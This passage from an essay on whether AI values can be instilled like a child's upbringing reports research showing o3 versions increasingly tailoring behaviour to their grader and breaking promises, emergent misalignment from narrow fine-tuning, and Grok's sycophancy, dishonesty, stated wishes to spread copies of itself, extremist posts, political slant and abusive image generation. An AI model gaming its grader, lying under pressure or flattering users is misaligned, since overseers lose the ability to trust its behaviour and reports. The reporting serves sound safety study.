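*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found signs that it can fade. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

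The researchers wanted to know whether a model would change its behaviour if it came to believe something different about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might have made the model suspect a test, so they fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts instead. They also had to distinguish pleasing the grader from pleasing everyone else, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too. So they made two copies of each version of the model. The documents for one copy said that the grader wanted one style and users wanted the opposite, and the documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style showed whether the model followed the grader's preference or the users'.

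Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the rise was clear on only some tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

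| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies of the late version differed only in what they had learned about the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but one broke its promise 9% of the time and the other almost 90%. The 9% alone might suggest that the late version had learned to keep its word. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes a case in which a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader would favor even ones, and the model answered 4.

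The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers already knew. After Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained an open model from OpenAI to cheat on coding tests, the model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. The results can't show that safety training would have failed, because these versions of o3 had none. Højmark and colleagues expect safety training to struggle, since a model that tailors its behavior to its grader can get full marks there too. They cite earlier work in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

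### Broad character from narrow lessons

Other experiments suggest that training can shape something like a general character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model then gave malicious or anti-human answers about a fifth of the time, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people.

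When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider effect disappeared. The code was just as insecure, but writing it no longer betrayed anyone. This is probably the best evidence for the child analogy, because a child may also learn different things from the same act, depending on what the act seems to mean.

A later study by Monte MacDiarmid and others (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on their tasks also behaved worse elsewhere. Treating the cheating as permitted during training reduced this effect but didn't always eliminate it.

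So a developer can change a model's general character with fairly narrow training. Musk needs this to be possible, but in these experiments the character that spread was bad. To build a truthful AI, developers would need honesty to spread in the same way, from cases a grader can check to cases it can't.

### Copying, inspecting and retraining

Developers can do things that no parent can. Højmark and colleagues could give copies of a model different beliefs and compare how the copies behaved. Developers can also partly inspect what happens inside a model. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and, according to Højmark and colleagues, found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. These methods may not keep working, because a more capable model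 might recognise that a belief had been planted and hide how it would otherwise behave.

A model's upbringing is also easier to undo than a child's, because the model can be retrained. Mossakowski and Grass cite a 2024 study in which 340 fine-tuning examples were enough to remove the protections a model had learned from human feedback. Anyone able to fine-tune a truthful AI might therefore be able to make it lie. A person can become less honest too, but that usually takes longer than a short training run.

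## Has xAI raised Grok the way the analogy recommends?

Grok shows how far xAI follows Musk's advice to give an AI good values early and never force it to lie. Grok's answers depend on how xAI trained it, on the system prompt, and often on web pages or posts it has just looked up. Only the training resembles an upbringing. A system prompt is more like instructions that parents give a child who is about to leave the house.

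### What xAI promises and what it measures

xAI (2026) gives its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". The phrase opens the latest version of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in force since 30 June 2026, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. The framework commits xAI to training against deception and against sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. It has no definition of truth-seeking and no numerical limit on dishonesty.

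In the same document, xAI calls a superintelligent AI escaping its developers' control "speculation", but Musk treats it as close to certain. If he's right, the framework should mostly cover the values Grok will have once nobody can overrule it, and xAI writes very little about those.

xAI did set a limit on dishonesty in August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Testers ask a question in a scenario that gives the model a reason to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and compare the two answers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the site AI Lab Watch, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. One lie in two is also an odd standard for a company that puts truth first. Grok 4 met it with a dishonesty rate of 43%.

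xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) explains how the company trains against such behaviour. Another language model judges how bad an action was, and the training program lowers Grok's reward accordingly. Grok 4.20's dishonesty rate fell to 27%, which xAI thinks may be due to better instruction-following. That improvement had a cost. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. If Grok's honesty comes partly from obedience, it will last only as long as the instructions are good.

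xAI also asked Grok 4.20 what it would do without any duties or constraints. Grok expressed a wish to improve its own intelligence, spread copies of itself and explore the universe. The last of these is what Musk hopes for from a curious AI, while the other two are standard fears about losing control. Such answers are weak evidence, since a model has read plenty of science fiction, but xAI deserves credit for publishing them. Neither the framework nor the recent cards include a test of curiosity itself.

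xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, came closest to defining its truth-seeking mission in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which lists factual correctness, up-to-date information and verifiability as core. The table compares the results in that card with those in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from the month before.

| SpaceXAI's own tests (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes unsupported factual claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |
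| Lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Gives up a correct answer for the user's wrong one | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Leans to one side on a contentious issue | 20.4% | Not reported |

The newer model did slightly worse on all three tests that both cards cover, though the rates are low and the differences may be due to chance. The lying rates can't be compared with Grok 4.20's much higher 27%, because SpaceXAI had reasonably stopped counting obvious role-play as lying.

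The 20.4% is harder to dismiss. To get it, SpaceXAI compared Grok's answers to opposing framings of the same question and counted those that favoured one side or gave an opinion where Grok should have stayed neutral. It called the result "contained", then left the measure out of the next model card. It also stopped reporting a tougher test of sycophancy, which compares Grok's replies to users with opposing beliefs, such as one who believes in aliens and one who doesn't. Grok 4.20's replies differed substantially in 35% of these pairs, about the same as Grok 4's.

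xAI has been unusually open about its system prompts. In Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), it gets credit for regularly releasing the full text, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released nothing. The practice seems to have lapsed since then. In September 2026, the prompts on SpaceXAI's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, still dated from 18 November 2025, before Grok 4.20, 4.5 or 4.6 came out.

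### Rewriting what Grok reads

Musk's most literal plan for raising Grok is to change the text it is trained on. In June 2025 he announced on X that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and then retrain the model on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain far too much garbage. He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts", by which he meant things that are politically incorrect but true.

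xAI has not announced that it has carried out the whole plan, but Grok already helps to teach its successors. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 wrote example solutions for fine-tuning Grok 4.6, and other model-generated material covered reasoning and technical subjects. Automatic checks screened out faulty examples. Checking a piece of code this way is much easier than checking a history of apartheid.

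Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, gives a better idea of what Grok might do to the rest of human knowledge. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a text classifier to estimate whether a supporter of conservatives or of liberals wrote each sentence. In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies and 53% of the Democratic ones read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

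In a later sample of 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos found that the more conservative a politician was, the more conservative their biography sounded on both sites, and the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies sounded more liberal on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Grok may therefore be writing about each politician the way that politician's supporters would, rather than favouring Republicans as the earlier result suggests. Koch and Posztos detected no extra help for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee spent money.

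The classifier can't reliably distinguish a writer who holds a view from one who describes it, and other companies' models might produce the same pattern. Still, a model trained on a corpus rewritten like this would learn from text that was more partisan in both directions, which isn't what Musk means by deleting errors. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models, including Grok, judge the neutrality of articles about members of government. Grok rated its own encyclopedia's content as biased.

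In court in April 2026, Musk seemed much less worried about bad training data. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist content. Musk answered that reading something racist or sexist "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. That is true of most people, and later training can correct a model too. But if it's true of Grok, rewriting the corpus is less urgent than he suggested.

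### Grok's failures in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, some users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X. The reasoning it displayed included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An employee had added the line to the system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for approval. xAI removed the line. The software developer Simon Willison later quoted xAI's explanation that the company leaves its prompts unprotected so users can see what it asks Grok to do.

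Somebody at xAI told Grok, an AI meant to seek the truth, to disregard evidence against Musk. This was the plainest breach of Musk's own rule, though the instruction came after Grok's training and was not part of it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated posts on X, including one about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It reversed the change and promised to monitor Grok around the clock and review future edits to the prompt. It also began publishing the prompts, in which it told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The fault again lay in an instruction, and for the second time in three months one person had been able to change Grok's public answers without anyone else's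 approval.

The antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025, in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", are harder to classify. xAI deleted posts and removed a recently added instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Four days later xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation, saying that a code change had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt, match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human, which xAI said led it to echo extremist users. The company said the underlying model was not to blame.

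Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI quoted, about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, was missing from the history of its published prompts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically.

Musk blamed a trait, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, whereas xAI had blamed an instruction. Both explanations were probably right. The old instructions set off the posts, but someone with firm values doesn't praise Hitler after being told to be blunt and match the tone of the conversation. The July posts therefore reflect badly on how xAI raised Grok as well as on how it managed the prompt.

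Reporters criticized Musk for not mentioning the posts when he praised good values at the Grok 4 livestream. xAI is not known to have replied.

Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When AFP asked about New York's mayoral election, Grok named Zohran Mamdani's proposals but warned that some "could conflict with Elon's vision". It mentioned Musk in only some answers and denied having instructions to consult him.

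xAI's explanation supported the denial. Asked for an opinion, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had none, but that xAI had built it, and so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* instead treats the weighing of X users' posts, Musk's among them, as part of the model's design. Either way, the behaviour didn't depend on a line in the prompt telling Grok to consult Musk. Of the four episodes of 2025, this one looks most like the result of an upbringing, and xAI fixed it with a late instruction, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

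A different kind of failure had far more serious consequences in January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of others from their photographs, including images of children. Requests for suggestive or undressed images averaged nearly 6,700 an hour, according to Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*. The organisation, which reviews media for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". Several governments opened investigations, some banned the service, and xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people. To prevent this, Grok needed to care about the people in the photographs. Truthfulness would not have been enough, because Grok could carry out the requests without lying to anyone.

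### What outside testers found

Andrew Maynard, who directs the Future of Being Human initiative at Arizona State University, tested Grok 4 in the week of its launch (*What's Grok 4's "Moral Character"?*, 2025). He asked it a long series of questions about an imaginary place beyond Earth with four intelligent beings, only one of them human. He hoped the unfamiliar setting would stop the model from telling him what he wanted to hear. He presented the results as a chart of character traits rather than a score. The test can show how Grok reasons about an invented world, but its posts on X are better evidence of how it treated real people that week.

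Political slant is easier to measure, and Musk has made it a selling point. In March 2026 he called Grok 4.20 "BASED", which roughly means unafraid of liberal disapproval, according to *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026).

Independent tests of Grok's political slant conflict. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested several models for *The Washington Post* on political questions designed by academics. On average, Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, despite its reputation. The testing company Vetto ran models through 54 scenarios, each a conversation of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user, and had four other models judge the results. Grok 4.3 ranked first for neutrality with 72%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 57% and GPT-5.5 with 34%.

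In Sweden, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared the same version of Grok with five other models. The six models wrote 148,302 texts, covering 77 kinds of writing task on each of 107 policy proposals, in three wordings. Grok 4.3 differed from the others mainly on migration, crime and gender. No model clearly favoured a party, though all six were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Grok's texts contained more of Musk's values. The study did not measure what caused the difference.

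Grok showed a larger slant when researchers forced it to choose. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%.

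Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers cut off its web access. So the slant depended heavily on what Grok looked up. But Grok chose the search terms, and it may not have known the candidates without the web. The researchers also noticed hidden extra instructions in some requests to Grok, so the model's training may not be the only cause of the slant.

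Convovo tested the models through the developer interface. The consumer apps refused to pick a candidate, but Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, got around the refusal with simple prompts, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). SpaceXAI did not comment in time for publication.

Two models that almost always disagree about whom to vote for can't both be basing their answers only on the evidence. A truth-seeking model would more plausibly have answered that the choice depends on what the voter wants.

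### "Why would it be a card?"

At the trial in April 2026, Savitt asked Musk whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a company's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Axios reported that Musk smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI had published its own card for Grok 4.20 about three weeks earlier. Musk may have been mocking the phrase, but someone who compares building AI to raising a child, and thinks only the AI's values will protect humanity, might be expected to know where his company reports on those values.

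xAI has become more punctual with these documents. It released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) noted, and published a card about six weeks later. The card for Grok 4.6 carries the date of the model's release, and SpaceXAI openly listed its corrections five days afterwards, including one to the honesty result.

Grok's model cards have shifted their focus from safety toward capabilities. The Grok 4.20 card is eight pages long and mostly about safety. It includes an audit of whether Grok would sabotage its operators, encourage a user's delusions or go along with misuse. The Grok 4.6 card is about 40 pages long, and SpaceXAI states that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. It includes extensive tests of refusals and of hacking and biology skills, but no comparable audit.

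SpaceX went public between the publication of the two cards, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Nothing shows that the listing caused the change in the cards. But Musk had testified that the people who build AGI should not have to produce financial returns, and he acknowledged in the same testimony that xAI was a for-profit company.
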